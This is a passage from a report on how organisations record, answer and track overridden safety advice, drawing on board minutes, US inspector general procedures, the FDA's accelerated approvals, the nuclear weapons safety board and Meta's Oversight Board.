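Minutes will not protect a board that knowingly breaks the law. Delaware law allows directors to take lawful risks, even foolish ones, but not to violate a safety regulation because the fine would be cheaper than compliance. If advisers warn that a launch would be illegal, the board needs to resolve whether it is legal before voting.

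On balance, directors are personally better off with a candid record. Most large Delaware companies have charters that shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, and reasons written at the time are good evidence of good faith. A candid record may increase what the company itself pays if injured customers sue, but directors who would not want a jury to read their reasons should probably reconsider the decision.

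### What legal privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. It therefore protects a lawyer's opinion on whether a launch would lead to lawsuits, but not the results of a battery test. An engineer cannot make a safety report privileged by copying in a lawyer.

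Legal privilege may cover an expert whom a lawyer hires to help with legal advice, so companies are tempted to commission safety reviews through their lawyers. But a company cannot easily use such a review in its own defence, because directors who say they relied on privileged advice will generally have to disclose it. Shareholders can also sometimes obtain privileged documents if they show good cause, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in a 2014 case about Walmart.

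The secretary should put legal advice in a separate paragraph so the company can black it out without hiding anything else. The safety advice and the board's reasons should go outside that paragraph, even if a lawyer was in the room.

### A model minute

Suppose the decision about the hospital pump with the faulty battery had gone to the company's board on 18 March. The minutes could record it in about 100 words.

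> The board considered hospital sales of the pump. On 15 March directors received the safety panel's report of 3 March and the chief executive's written reasons. Dr Osei, the panel's chair, advised delaying all sales until the supplier fixes the battery (recommendation 4) and answered questions for 25 minutes. Directors asked why hospitals could not wait. The chief executive said the new battery would take five months. The board voted 6 to 1 to reject recommendation 4 for hospital wards and adopted the chief executive's written reasons. Ms Lind dissented because nurses in the trial had expected stoppages. The head of safety will report stoppages to the board on 1 September.

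| Words in the minute | Why they are there |
|---|---|
| "On 15 March directors received" | They had three days to read the papers, which the secretary files with the minutes |
| "advised delaying all sales" | This is the panel's actual recommendation, and Dr Osei should check the wording before the board approves it |
| "for 25 minutes" | Judges look at how long a board spent on a subject |
| "Directors asked why" | The board tested the chief executive's case, and no individual's remark is on record |
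| "to reject recommendation 4" | Nobody can later describe the decision as consistent with the advice |
| "adopting the written reasons" | The minute stays short, and there is only one version of the reasons |
| "Ms Lind dissented because" | She avoids the presumption of assent, and a reviewer can later check her concern against events |
| "on 1 September" | If no report arrives, the gap will be obvious |

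The agenda and slides can be valuable evidence too. Renck describes a second ruling from August 2026, in a case about Odfjell Terminals. The company's directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a matter at a two-day meeting. The judge found that they probably had, because it was on the agenda and in the slides, and there had been plenty of time to discuss it.

A board committee that decides on safety matters, such as OpenAI's, should keep minutes to the same standard.

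The model minute records the pump decision without making it look better than it was. The chief executive said how long the new battery would take, but not why hospitals could not wait five months, and the directors apparently did not press the point. Ms Lind or Dr Osei could raise this omission as soon as they read the draft.

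## How inspectors general get an answer and track it

At most large US government agencies, the inspector general keeps checking what happened to each recommendation. Managers may refuse one, but they must do so in writing and by a deadline. The pump company has nobody whose job is to ask again why hospitals could not wait five months.

The rules come mainly from two texts. The Inspector General Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, governs what inspectors general publish and report to Congress. Circular A-50, from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how agencies should respond to inspectors general. OMB (2024) rewrote the circular in November 2024, replacing the 1982 version.

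### From draft report to closure

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report and comments | Auditors send managers a draft, and managers respond to each recommendation | Set by the auditors |
| Final report | The inspector general sends the recommendations to the agency head and to Congress | Three days to post them online |
| Management decision | The agency head accepts or rejects each recommendation | Six months after the report |
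| Final action | The agency finishes whatever it decided to do | 12 months after the report |
| Closure | The recommendation comes off the open list | None |

In their comments, managers state whether they concur, partly concur or do not concur. The circular requires those who concur to state what they will do and by when, and those who disagree to explain why. Managers who object on legal grounds must give the legal basis.

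The final report usually includes the managers' comments and the auditors' evaluation of them, so a reader can compare the recommendation, the refusal and the auditors' answer in one document. Few FDA advisory committees have ever had such a record. The managers' comments on a draft are provisional. The agency states its final position in the management decision, which must cover every finding and recommendation in the report.

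If the two sides still disagree, the agency makes the final decision. Under the circular, each agency head must appoint a senior "follow-up official", and the inspector general reports significant disagreements to that person. But OMB allows a recommendation to count as "resolved" once managers have decided to do nothing about it. The follow-up official then settles the matter on the basis of that decision.

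This arrangement makes sense because auditors who could impose their recommendations would soon be running the programmes they audit. Its weakness is that the follow-up official works for the agency head, who may have approved the refusal. An inspector general can ask managers to reconsider but cannot make them answer again, unlike the US board for nuclear weapons sites, which can reaffirm a recommendation after a rejection.

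Agencies must give a more direct answer to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress. An agency head who receives a GAO recommendation must tell congressional committees in writing within 180 days what the agency has done or plans to do. The circular treats the recommendation as resolved only when Congress and GAO have that letter.

### How a refusal reaches Congress

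Every six months, an inspector general sends the agency head a report on the office's work. The agency head has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments. If the inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head has seven days to forward a special report on it.

If an agency has not finished agreed work within 12 months, the inspector general must list it in each six-monthly report until the work is done. The agency head must also explain the delay to Congress, unless managers made their decision within the past year or an appeal is under way.

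The Act is less strict about refusals. If managers conclude that no action is necessary, "final action" legally occurs on the day they decide. An agency that agrees to fix something and runs late may therefore have to explain the delay repeatedly, but a refusal leaves no action to complete.

The Act used to make up for this by requiring inspectors general to report any significant management decision they disagreed with. Congress replaced that part of the list in December 2022, and the new version no longer expressly requires this, though inspectors general may still object to a decision. They must now identify every earlier recommendation on which corrective action is incomplete. The old wording is still easy to find because Congress re-enacted the whole Act four days later from an earlier text, and govinfo prints the changes only in the notes.

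The 2019 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act partly fills the gap by requiring agencies to report which recommendations they have not implemented and why. OMB revised Circular A-50 in part to match the Act. Agencies must now keep a record for each recommendation that contains either a timeline or a "detailed justification" for not acting.

### What the closure figures measure

The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) covers the FDA and the Medicare programme and publishes the status of its recommendations online. On 11 September 2026, its *Recommendations Tracker* showed 1,051 unimplemented recommendations and 3,529 "implemented and closed" since the 2017 financial year, so 77% of the 4,580 total were no longer open. In mid-May, the figures were 1,085 and 3,387. The office took about 142 recommendations off the open list over those four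 months, but the number still open fell by only 34 because it added new ones.

The 77% figure is not an implementation rate. According to HHS-OIG's *About the Recommendations Tracker*, a recommendation can leave the open list in four ways:

- "Closed Implemented": the agency attests that it has acted and supplies evidence.
- "Closed Acceptable Alternative": the agency did something else that met the same goal.
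- "Closed Unimplemented": the inspector general's office concluded that implementation was no longer feasible.
- "Closed Superseded": a newer recommendation took its place.

Only the first two mean that the agency did what the auditors wanted. Users can filter the tracker to separate the four, but the headline figure combines them. The open list also mixes outright refusals, recommendations too new for a reply, and others that the agency has accepted and is working on.

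Even an accurate implementation rate would be a poor guide to risk, because it counts every recommendation the same. An agency that adopts nine recommendations about filing and rejects one about patient safety scores 90%. Cheap and uncontroversial recommendations also tend to close first. HHS-OIG seems aware of this, since each year it picks out the unimplemented recommendations it thinks would do the most good. An auditor judged by the rate would be tempted to recommend only what managers already planned to do.

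Some serious findings are never counted because they come without recommendations. In 2022, HHS-OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined drugs whose makers still had to prove their benefit to the FDA. More than a third of the applications with unfinished trials were past the trials' original completion dates. The government insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent over $18 billion on the overdue drugs in four years. The review made no recommendations, so the FDA had nothing to accept or refuse, and nobody had anything to track.

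### The review of accelerated approvals

The FDA's approval of aducanumab led to a second review, which did make recommendations. HHS-OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined whether other drugs had reached the market in a similar way. The office reviewed 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had approved through the accelerated pathway from 1992 to 2021. It chose ten because people it interviewed had called their approvals concerning, and drew the other 14 at random from the rest.

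The reviewers read the FDA's file on each drug. They looked for departures from the company's original analysis plan, disagreements among staff or advisers, and poorly documented meetings with the company. They did not judge whether the FDA was right to approve any of the drugs.

Three approvals raised concerns: aducanumab, eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC), a drug meant to reduce the risk of premature birth. All three were among the ten that the office had deliberately chosen, so "three of 24" is not an estimate of how common such approvals are. None of the 14 randomly chosen cases raised the same concerns, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be nearly one in five.

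The case of the drug HPC shows how a disagreement can end while the problem remains. The FDA's reviewers at first doubted both the main trial and the measure of success it used. After three rounds of review they all supported approval, which the FDA granted in 2011. The statistical reviewer agreed on the understanding that a later trial would address most of the remaining concerns. That trial failed in 2019. The company refused to withdraw the drug, the FDA did not hold a hearing until October 2022, and HPC stayed on the market until April 2023.

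Meeting records were incomplete. The aducanumab file documented five meetings with Biogen in the year to July 2020, while the congressional investigators counted at least 40. Across the whole sample, the reviewers found mentions of 152 meetings, about a quarter of which had neither minutes nor a summary.

HHS-OIG made two recommendations. The first was that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on a particular drug. The council is a group of senior officials from across the FDA that Congress had ordered the agency to create in 2022. It met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report on its activities. HHS-OIG suggested three triggers for the council's advice: the review team cannot agree, an advisory committee raises significant concerns, or the company relies on analyses outside its original plan. The second was that the FDA make sure its meetings with companies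 are properly documented.

The FDA answered in October 2024, before the final report came out in January 2025.

| | Use the council for disputed drugs | Document meetings with companies |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's reply | Did not concur | Concurred |
| What it offered | Advice from the leaders of the centre reviewing the drug | Procedures it had recently updated, with no further steps |
| HHS-OIG's answer | Asked the FDA to reconsider | Asked for evidence of the new procedures |
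| Status since 18 May 2026 | Closed Unimplemented | Closed Implemented |

One of the FDA's two reasons for refusing to use the council was that officials from other centres would have to spend scarce time learning about each drug. HHS-OIG replied that the burden would be small because few approvals had raised concerns, and that the FDA could call on only some of the council's members. The random part of the sample supports this reply, since none of its 14 drugs would obviously have needed the council.

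The other reason was that the FDA worried giving advice would disqualify council members from deciding later appeals. If the FDA tries to withdraw a drug and the company appeals, the commissioner can ask another official to decide, as long as that person "has not participated in the proposed withdrawal". Advising on a withdrawal could disqualify council members, but HHS-OIG wanted the council's advice before approval, which is a different decision. The FDA could also have kept one senior official out of each case so that someone could decide an appeal.

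The FDA's alternative would not have helped much in the cases that prompted the review. The head of the drug centre overruled the reviewers in the eteplirsen case, and in the aducanumab case the head of the centre also supported approval. Asking the centre's leaders for advice would have meant consulting people who had already made up their minds, whereas the council would have brought in officials from elsewhere in the agency.

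HHS-OIG nevertheless closed the recommendation after 16 months as "Closed Unimplemented", which it defines as no longer feasible to implement. The FDA had only called the idea inefficient. The HHS-OIG page on the review gives the status and date but no reason. The recommendation is now counted in the "implemented and closed" total, so a casual reader could mistake it for a success.

### Agreement without action, and closure on paper

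The second recommendation went better, but it shows that an agency can concur while committing to very little. The FDA agreed that documentation matters but said it saw no need to do anything more. It may well have been right, since it had already changed its procedures. But a new procedure shows only that staff have instructions. To learn whether staff follow them, someone would have to compare the meetings mentioned in the files on a few recent drugs with the minutes.

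GAO (1992) examined whether managers at four agencies properly closed and documented their inspectors general's recommendations, and asked OMB to spell out what an agency must do before closing one. GAO wrote that weak commitment from managers had made audits less effective and led to losses in federal programmes. The 1982 circular nevertheless stayed in force for another 32 years. The new one tells the follow-up official to confirm with the inspector general, "as appropriate", that the agency has done what it reported, a qualifier that leaves agencies plenty of room to skip the check.

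It helps if managers cannot close a recommendation themselves. HHS-OIG once recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare make nursing homes systematically document the discharges they initiate. The agency refused, said that tracking these discharges would take a lot of resources, and suggested that the auditors consider the matter closed. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, the tracker still listed the recommendation as open and unimplemented. An open entry keeps the refusal on record, though it does not force anyone to act.

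An organisation that copies this system should record the answer, the action and the result separately. For the FDA's meetings, the answer was "concur", the action was a revised procedure, and the result would be the share of recent meetings that have minutes. The organisation should also label refusals as refusals and count them separately from completed work. If the auditor closes a refused recommendation, the record should include the auditor's reason for no longer pursuing it.

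### The dismissals of 2025

This process depends on auditors being willing to keep an unwelcome recommendation open. The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest agencies and can remove them. According to Law&Crime, Congress tightened the rules on removal in 2022 because President Trump had removed inspectors general in his first term and explained little beyond saying he had lost confidence in them. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, along with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

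On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without doing either, as Government Executive (2025) reported. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. One was Christi Grimm, the inspector general for health, whose office published the review of accelerated approvals that month. There is no evidence that her removal affected how the office later closed the FDA's recommendations, but it is harder to be confident in such decisions when the previous inspector general was dismissed with so little explanation.

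Grimm and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that even if they returned, the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later, so they had not shown irreparable harm. CBS News reported that senators had asked Trump for the missing reasons and, according to the ruling, had received no answer. By then he had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

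The ruling is understandable but leaves the duty to give reasons very weak. The notice period gives Congress a month to object while the inspector general is still in office, and a declaration eight months later cannot restore that opportunity. As a further, modest safeguard, the acting replacement must tell Congress within 15 days what work was under way. This makes it harder to drop an audit quietly, though it does not guarantee that anyone will finish it.

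Reyes paused the rest of the case, including the claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not limit the president's grounds for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority thought the president must be able to remove at will any officer who wields executive power but said it was not ruling on other officials.

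That reasoning helps the government, but it does not settle the inspectors general's case. Under the Inspector General Act, the president can remove them for any reason but must tell Congress the reason first. The inspectors general can also argue that they audit and recommend, while the commission issues binding rules and takes companies to court. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, and scheduled a conference for late August.

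A private organisation does not face this constitutional problem. It can give the power to dismiss its auditor to someone other than the executives being audited, and it can delay any dismissal until the reasons are on file and the auditor has had a chance to answer them.

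## Giving the adviser a second round

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, unlike an inspector general, can make the US Secretary of Energy answer a second time after rejecting its advice. Congress created the Board in 1988 to give independent advice on safety at nuclear weapons sites, but the Board cannot order the Department of Energy to do anything. GAO says the Board oversees about 100 facilities across 10 active sites. The Department owns these facilities and regulates their safety, so without the Board nobody outside the Department would routinely check its judgement.

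### The procedure

The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, with findings and data | The Board sends it to the Secretary | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comments on the draft | The Secretary may reply | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| Final recommendation | The Board publishes it | The public has 30 days to comment |
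| First answer | The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| Reply to a rejection | The Board reaffirms or revises its advice | None |
| Final decision | The Secretary decides, publishes the reasoning and reports to six congressional committees | 30 days to decide, no limit for publishing |
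| Implementation plan | The Secretary sends it to the Board | 90 days after publication, plus 45 if the Secretary explains the delay |
| Completion | The Secretary carries out the plan | One year, or a report to Congress on the delay |

If the Secretary rejects any part of the Board's advice, the Board must either reaffirm the advice or revise it. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President decides instead of the Secretary and must give the committees reasons for the decision. The published documents leave out classified information.

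If the Board replied to a rejection within a month, the exchange from draft to final decision could take about four and a half months, compared with almost 23 months for Recommendation 2020-1.

### Recommendation 2020-1

Private contractors run most of the weapons sites. A federal regulation requires them to analyse the hazards of each facility and the controls that keep it safe, and the Department approves the analysis. In August 2018 the Department proposed changes to this regulation, one of which would end the Department's yearly approval of updates to the analysis. The Board sent comments that October and received no formal response, according to its later letter (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2020).

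In October 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent the Secretary of Energy a draft recommendation. The Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) includes the letters that followed. The Department asked for 60 more days to comment and got 30. Its comments defended its existing standards at length but did not discuss anything connected with the proposed changes to its regulation, because the Board would publish the correspondence and the Department did not want to reveal its thinking before the regulation was final. It offered a briefing instead. The draft stage was therefore least useful on the proposed changes, which were the main points in dispute.

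The Board issued the recommendation, in 11 parts, on 21 February 2020. On 11 June the Department of Energy (2020) rejected eight parts and partly accepted three. It rejected five because it was still considering those subjects as it revised the regulation, and the other three because they fell outside that revision. The Department could use one or other of these reasons to reject any advice about the regulation. ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg* (2020) pointed out that some of the rejections did not reflect disagreement with the Board.

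The Board protested in September that it expected the Department to accept or reject advice on "technical substance". The complaint was mostly fair, though the Department had explained in some detail why it thought yearly approval unnecessary. On 19 October the Department published the final regulation, which left out yearly approval. The Board had not yet formally replied, and the procedure did not require the Department to wait until it had.

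The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2021) held an online public meeting about the recommendation in December 2020. The Board (2021) reaffirmed its advice with revisions on 1 June 2021, nearly a year after the rejection. The new Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, had 30 days to make a final decision. Granholm (2021) wrote on 2 August, a month after that deadline, that the Department needed more time, although the law provides no extension at this stage. She accepted the recommendation on 8 September. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) went to Congress in late October, 20 months after the Board issued its advice, and the decision appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November.

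### What the second round changed

In the second round, the Department of Energy (2021) changed eight rejections of the Board's advice to acceptances, but the actions it promised in its final decision changed much less.

| Subject | First answer, June 2020 | Board's revised request | Final decision, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly approval of safety analyses | Rejected, because the revision was under way | Regular reviews, with no fixed interval | Accepted: will evaluate its standards and revise them "as necessary" |
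| Study of why yearly approvals had run into trouble | Rejected, for the same reason | One independent review in place of two studies | Accepted: will carry out a review |
| "Defence in depth" in the regulation | Rejected, but will analyse whether to change the regulation | Essentially the same as before | Accepted, and will analyse whether to change the regulation |

The Department argued that yearly approval made contractors submit the same changes twice, because they already needed its permission for any change that went beyond the approved analysis. The Board replied that a reviewer who looks at changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, as well as errors that have been in the analysis from the start. It added that contractors report possible gaps in their analyses many times a year. Both arguments are reasonable, and a count of the errors that yearly reviews had caught would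 have helped to choose between them. The requirement for yearly approval had gone by the time the Board replied, so the Board settled for regular reviews. The Department, which had at first refused, promised to look at its standards.

The Board gained most from the study of past difficulties. It thought that if contractors and officials struggled to complete the yearly approvals, the Department should find out why before abolishing the approvals. The Department still denied that there was a safety problem, but agreed to an independent review of how contractors prepare their analyses. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2024) records that the Department sent the Board this review in December 2023.

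Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure does not release radioactive material. The Board wanted the regulation to require it, because the order that already required it applied to existing facilities only if their contracts included the order. The Department thought its other standards covered it well enough. In 2020 it rejected this part of the advice but promised a "regulatory analysis" of whether to change the regulation. In 2021 it accepted the same advice and promised the same analysis, in almost the same words.

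The Department had a legitimate reason for caution, since an agency that promises the outcome of a rulemaking in advance makes public comment pointless. But "we will study this and may not do it" would have been a more accurate answer than "accepted". It is hard to know how much the Board's arguments achieved, because a new administration took office between the two answers and might have been more receptive anyway.

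Connery (2021), the Board's chair, replied that despite the label, some of the Department's responses "do not fully embrace" the recommended actions. The Department submitted its plan in June 2022, about 12 weeks after the extended deadline. Connery (2022) judged that the plan could achieve most of the Board's objectives if the Department carried it out with the Board's concerns in mind.

The Department of Energy has not finished this work. In May 2026 it told Congress that it had completed 11 of the plan's 17 milestones before October 2024 and that three others were late (Department of Energy, 2026). It had paused work on its standards while it dealt with executive orders. Much of the Board's revised advice was about those standards, so the pause affects the central part of the recommendation.

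### Two quicker exchanges

Two other recommendations went through the same procedure in about seven months each, with quite different results.

| | 2010-1 | 2019-2 | 2020-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How to show that a facility is safe enough | Tritium facilities at Savannah River | The nuclear safety regulation |
| First answer | Partly accepted | Rejected in full | Mostly rejected |
| Board's reply | Reaffirmed, with clarifications | Reaffirmed unchanged | Reaffirmed, with revisions |
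| Days the Board took to reply | 58 | 86 | 355 |
| Days until the final decision | 30 | 29 | 99 |
| Final decision | First answer kept | Rejected again | Accepted |

Recommendation 2010-1 shows how a second round can help even when the formal answer doesn't change. The Department of Energy (2011) had refused to commit to one part because that part seemed to require officials to base safety approvals on numerical estimates of risk. The Board explained that it was not asking for this, and that the Department had some freedom in how it met the other parts. Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy, kept his first answer as the final decision but wrote that the clarifications would help the Department draw up a plan that satisfied both sides. The Board closed the recommendation in September 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes DOE Public- and Worker-Protection Directive Recommendation*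 (2016).

A misunderstanding like that is easier to clear up before anyone has taken a public position. The draft stage, which Congress added in 2013, lets the Secretary ask what the Board means before the Board finalises its advice.

The second round on Recommendation 2019-2 produced almost nothing new. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board warned that an accident there could expose a significant number of people to doses high enough to cause radiation sickness or death. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020), the Department answered that it was already making the necessary improvements and that further action would duplicate them. The Board replied that the improvements would not fully deal with the danger to workers, and reaffirmed its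 advice without changing a word. The Department rejected the advice again, complaining that the Board had offered no new information.

Part of the argument was about the Board's authority. Leone (2020), in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*, reports that the Board feared the Department had rejected the advice because most of the people at risk were the Department's own employees and contractors. The Department denied that the Board's authority was the issue. A decision-maker who thinks that advice exceeds the adviser's remit should say so plainly in the first answer, so that the second round can deal with the danger itself.

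Later events partly support both sides. In 2020 the Department described a new safety analysis for the site as nearly complete. According to its 2026 report, a combined analysis with additional controls took effect in October 2024. If this is the same analysis, the Department kept its promise but took more than four years, which was roughly what the Board had worried about.

### How often the Secretary refuses

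At least three recommendations since 2010 have gone to a second round, and the Board reaffirmed its advice each time. The Department rejected only one of them in full, the tritium recommendation. Eight years earlier, it had rejected parts of Recommendation 2010-1. Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, called the tritium decision the Department's first rejection of the Board's advice, which can be true only if partial rejections do not count.

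Any count of rejections depends on who decides what qualifies as one. In 2011 the Board considered that the Department had rejected its advice to test a computer model of a waste plant at Hanford, in Washington state, against nearly full-scale equipment. The Department replied that it agreed the model had to be accurate but had not yet concluded that those tests were necessary. It considered the question open, but it had not promised to run any tests.

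The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has a good remedy for answers like this. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to each of its recommendations within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then grades the reply. "Open—Acceptable Response" means the work is unfinished but on course, and "Closed—Unacceptable Action" means the NTSB has stopped pursuing a recommendation that the recipient did not satisfactorily carry out.

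The adviser chooses the grade, so a recipient cannot pass off a refusal as an acceptance by wording it more agreeably. The Department of Energy's two answers on defence in depth would presumably have received the same grade, since they promised the same thing. Grading is biased, however, because the NTSB judges compliance with its own advice and may mark down a refusal that was right. A reader therefore needs the recipient's reasons next to the grade.

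An organisation could easily combine the two systems by giving its adviser one chance to reply and then having the final answer graded. A reply would have helped the safety panel in the pump example, because the chief executive relied on a trial that ended after the panel had reported. The panel could not have addressed that trial in its written advice.

### The cost in time

A second round adds delay, but an adviser who has already studied the problem should be able to answer a rejection in days or weeks, particularly if the reply may deal only with the decision-maker's reasons. The 565 days between advice and final decision in the Board's case would be far too long for a product launch or the release of an AI model, but the Board itself used 355 of them in a step for which the law sets no deadline. Both sides moved much faster in the two earlier exchanges.

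A firm limit on both sides would also make it reasonable to hold the decision until the exchange is over. Otherwise the adviser may be arguing about something that has already happened, as the Board did with yearly approvals. In an emergency the decision-maker may have to act first, but should still answer the adviser afterwards.

### A board with one member

The procedure also needs an adviser who can use it. The law provides for five Board members, and at least three must take part for a quorum. DNFSB OIG (2025), the office of the Board's inspector general, reports that the Board had not had all five members since before the pandemic, and that Connery's retirement in January 2025 left two. Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member and acting chair, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*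 (2025).

GAO had warned that a single member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Spokesman-Review quoted a warning that after a year without a quorum the Board would essentially be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". The Board's formal recommendations do not bind the Secretary either, so that phrase is slightly misleading. The Board has lost the power to demand a published answer, and it could not reaffirm a recommendation if the Secretary now rejected it.

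The staff have kept working. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions an October 2025 report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. In the year to September 2025, the Department sent the Board more than 3,000 documents and took part in 12 meetings or briefings with it. But Board officials told GAO that the Department might take their letters less seriously without a full board behind them. In a dispute that year over ageing hoists at an underground waste site in New Mexico, the Department agreed that the hoists' reliability was a concern but denied that there was a safety problem.

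*DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigning post by nuclear-news, reports that the Board still had one member in August 2026 and accuses the Department of restricting the Board's resident inspectors. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports on the Nevada nuclear site and on a letter the Board's chair sent to Congress over the summer. The chair wrote that the Department had denied the Board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. Since 2019 the law has entitled the Board to "prompt and unfettered access", with some exceptions. The Department did supply thousands of documents, but supplying them does not resolve the complaint, because inspectors cannot arrange to watch dangerous work if they do not know when it will take place.

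The president appoints both the Secretary and the Board's members, and presidents of both parties have left seats empty. An organisation that copies this procedure should name alternates in advance and let someone other than the decision-maker fill vacancies. Otherwise the decision-maker can avoid the second round by keeping seats vacant so that nobody can request it.

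## What to publish and when

In the dispute over its nuclear safety regulation, the US Department of Energy left its planned changes out of its written comments because the safety board was going to publish those comments. Publication lets outsiders check an override, but people who expect it may leave out what matters most. An organisation can limit this problem by deciding separately what to publish, when, who may read it, and what to black out.

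### Four separate choices

| Choice | What more openness gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| What: the advice | Outsiders can see that the decision was an override | Advisers soften their wording, or the organisation stops asking them |
| What: the reasons | Outsiders can test them | Lawyers write them |
| What: the dissent | Readers learn where the decision is weakest | Staff keep quiet to avoid attention |
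| What: the names | Readers can check expertise and conflicts of interest | Harassment, or damage to a career |
| To whom | More readers find more mistakes | Competitors and attackers read it too |
| When | People can object before it is too late | Early news can upset markets or negotiations |
| With what redactions | Readers can follow the whole argument | Trade secrets, personal data or dangerous details get out |

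An organisation can decide separately when to publish a dissent, whether to name the dissenter, and how much to show each audience. It might publish the argument at once but withhold the name, or give a regulator the full text and the public a shorter version. The FDA has good reason to name the outside experts who vote on its committees. A junior engineer who still works for the manager they opposed has a better claim to anonymity, although withholding the name won't hide their identity from colleagues in a team of three.

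### Published dissents in Europe

The European Medicines Agency assesses new drugs for the EU, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, if the agency's scientific committee cannot agree, its opinion must include the majority position and the dissenting ones, with the grounds for each. The agency publishes the dissents with its assessment. If the Commission plans to depart from the agency's opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation to its draft decision.

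Readers therefore get the case against a drug at the same time as the case for it. The dissenters choose their own words, and nobody publishes the half-formed arguments that came earlier. The Commission's duty to explain covers departures in either direction, which the FDA's 2009 pledge apparently did not. The draft decision goes to national governments and the company, so the duty to explain is not quite a duty to publish.

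### The FDA's refusal letters

The FDA's action packages cover only the drugs it approves. Refusals are more awkward to publish because the company may still be seeking approval. The agency used to release a refusal letter only if it later approved the drug, so the public rarely saw letters about drugs that were never approved.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a single database. All of them concerned products it had since approved. Most were already public in the approval files, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). The FDA made a bigger change in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

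The best argument for publishing the letters is that confidentiality let companies choose which reasons for a refusal the public heard. The FDA cites a 2015 analysis by its own researchers, who found that companies announcing a refusal left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies did not mention the request about 40% of the time. *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, warns companies that investors can now compare their statements with the letters.

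RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* quoted a lawyer who thought the new policy might violate the agency's own disclosure rules. *Engaging With FDA's New Complete Response Letter Policy* (Rodel, Rubin and Runsten, 2026) dates a formal petition about the practice to 20 April 2026. According to Fierce Biotech, an unnamed drug company filed the petition, and the FDA suspended publication that month. The agency confirmed the pause to Fierce in July and posted 14 letters within days, the oldest dated 23 April.

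Debevoise's guide of 29 April still described prompt release as current practice, although releases had probably already paused. An organisation that stops publishing should announce it, because readers cannot otherwise tell a pause from a few weeks without refusals.

Publishing refusals also helps other companies avoid the same mistakes. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports on a paper that makes this case and argues that the FDA could do more to make the policy work.

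### Meta's answers to its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an outside Oversight Board that began work in 2020. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether to remove or restore particular posts, but it can reject the Board's recommendations about its rules. Meta committed to answering each recommendation publicly within a fixed time.

The company and the Board both publish impressive success rates, but they count different things.

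| Source | Recommendations | Headline figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, to December 2025 | 326 | 80% | Commitments to implement, and to explore whether implementation is feasible |
| Oversight Board, for 2024 | 317 | 74% | Work that is done, work in progress, and work Meta says it already does |

The first row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* and the second from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. Neither percentage measures how much work was completed. About 65 recommendations fall outside Meta's 80%, but the figure does not show how many of them Meta refused.

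Exploring feasibility can also end in a refusal. The Oversight Board used the label "Recommendation declined after feasibility assessment" for a request that Meta at least give examples under its rule on dangerous individuals and organisations. If Meta's total is based on its first answers, the total could include such a recommendation as a success.

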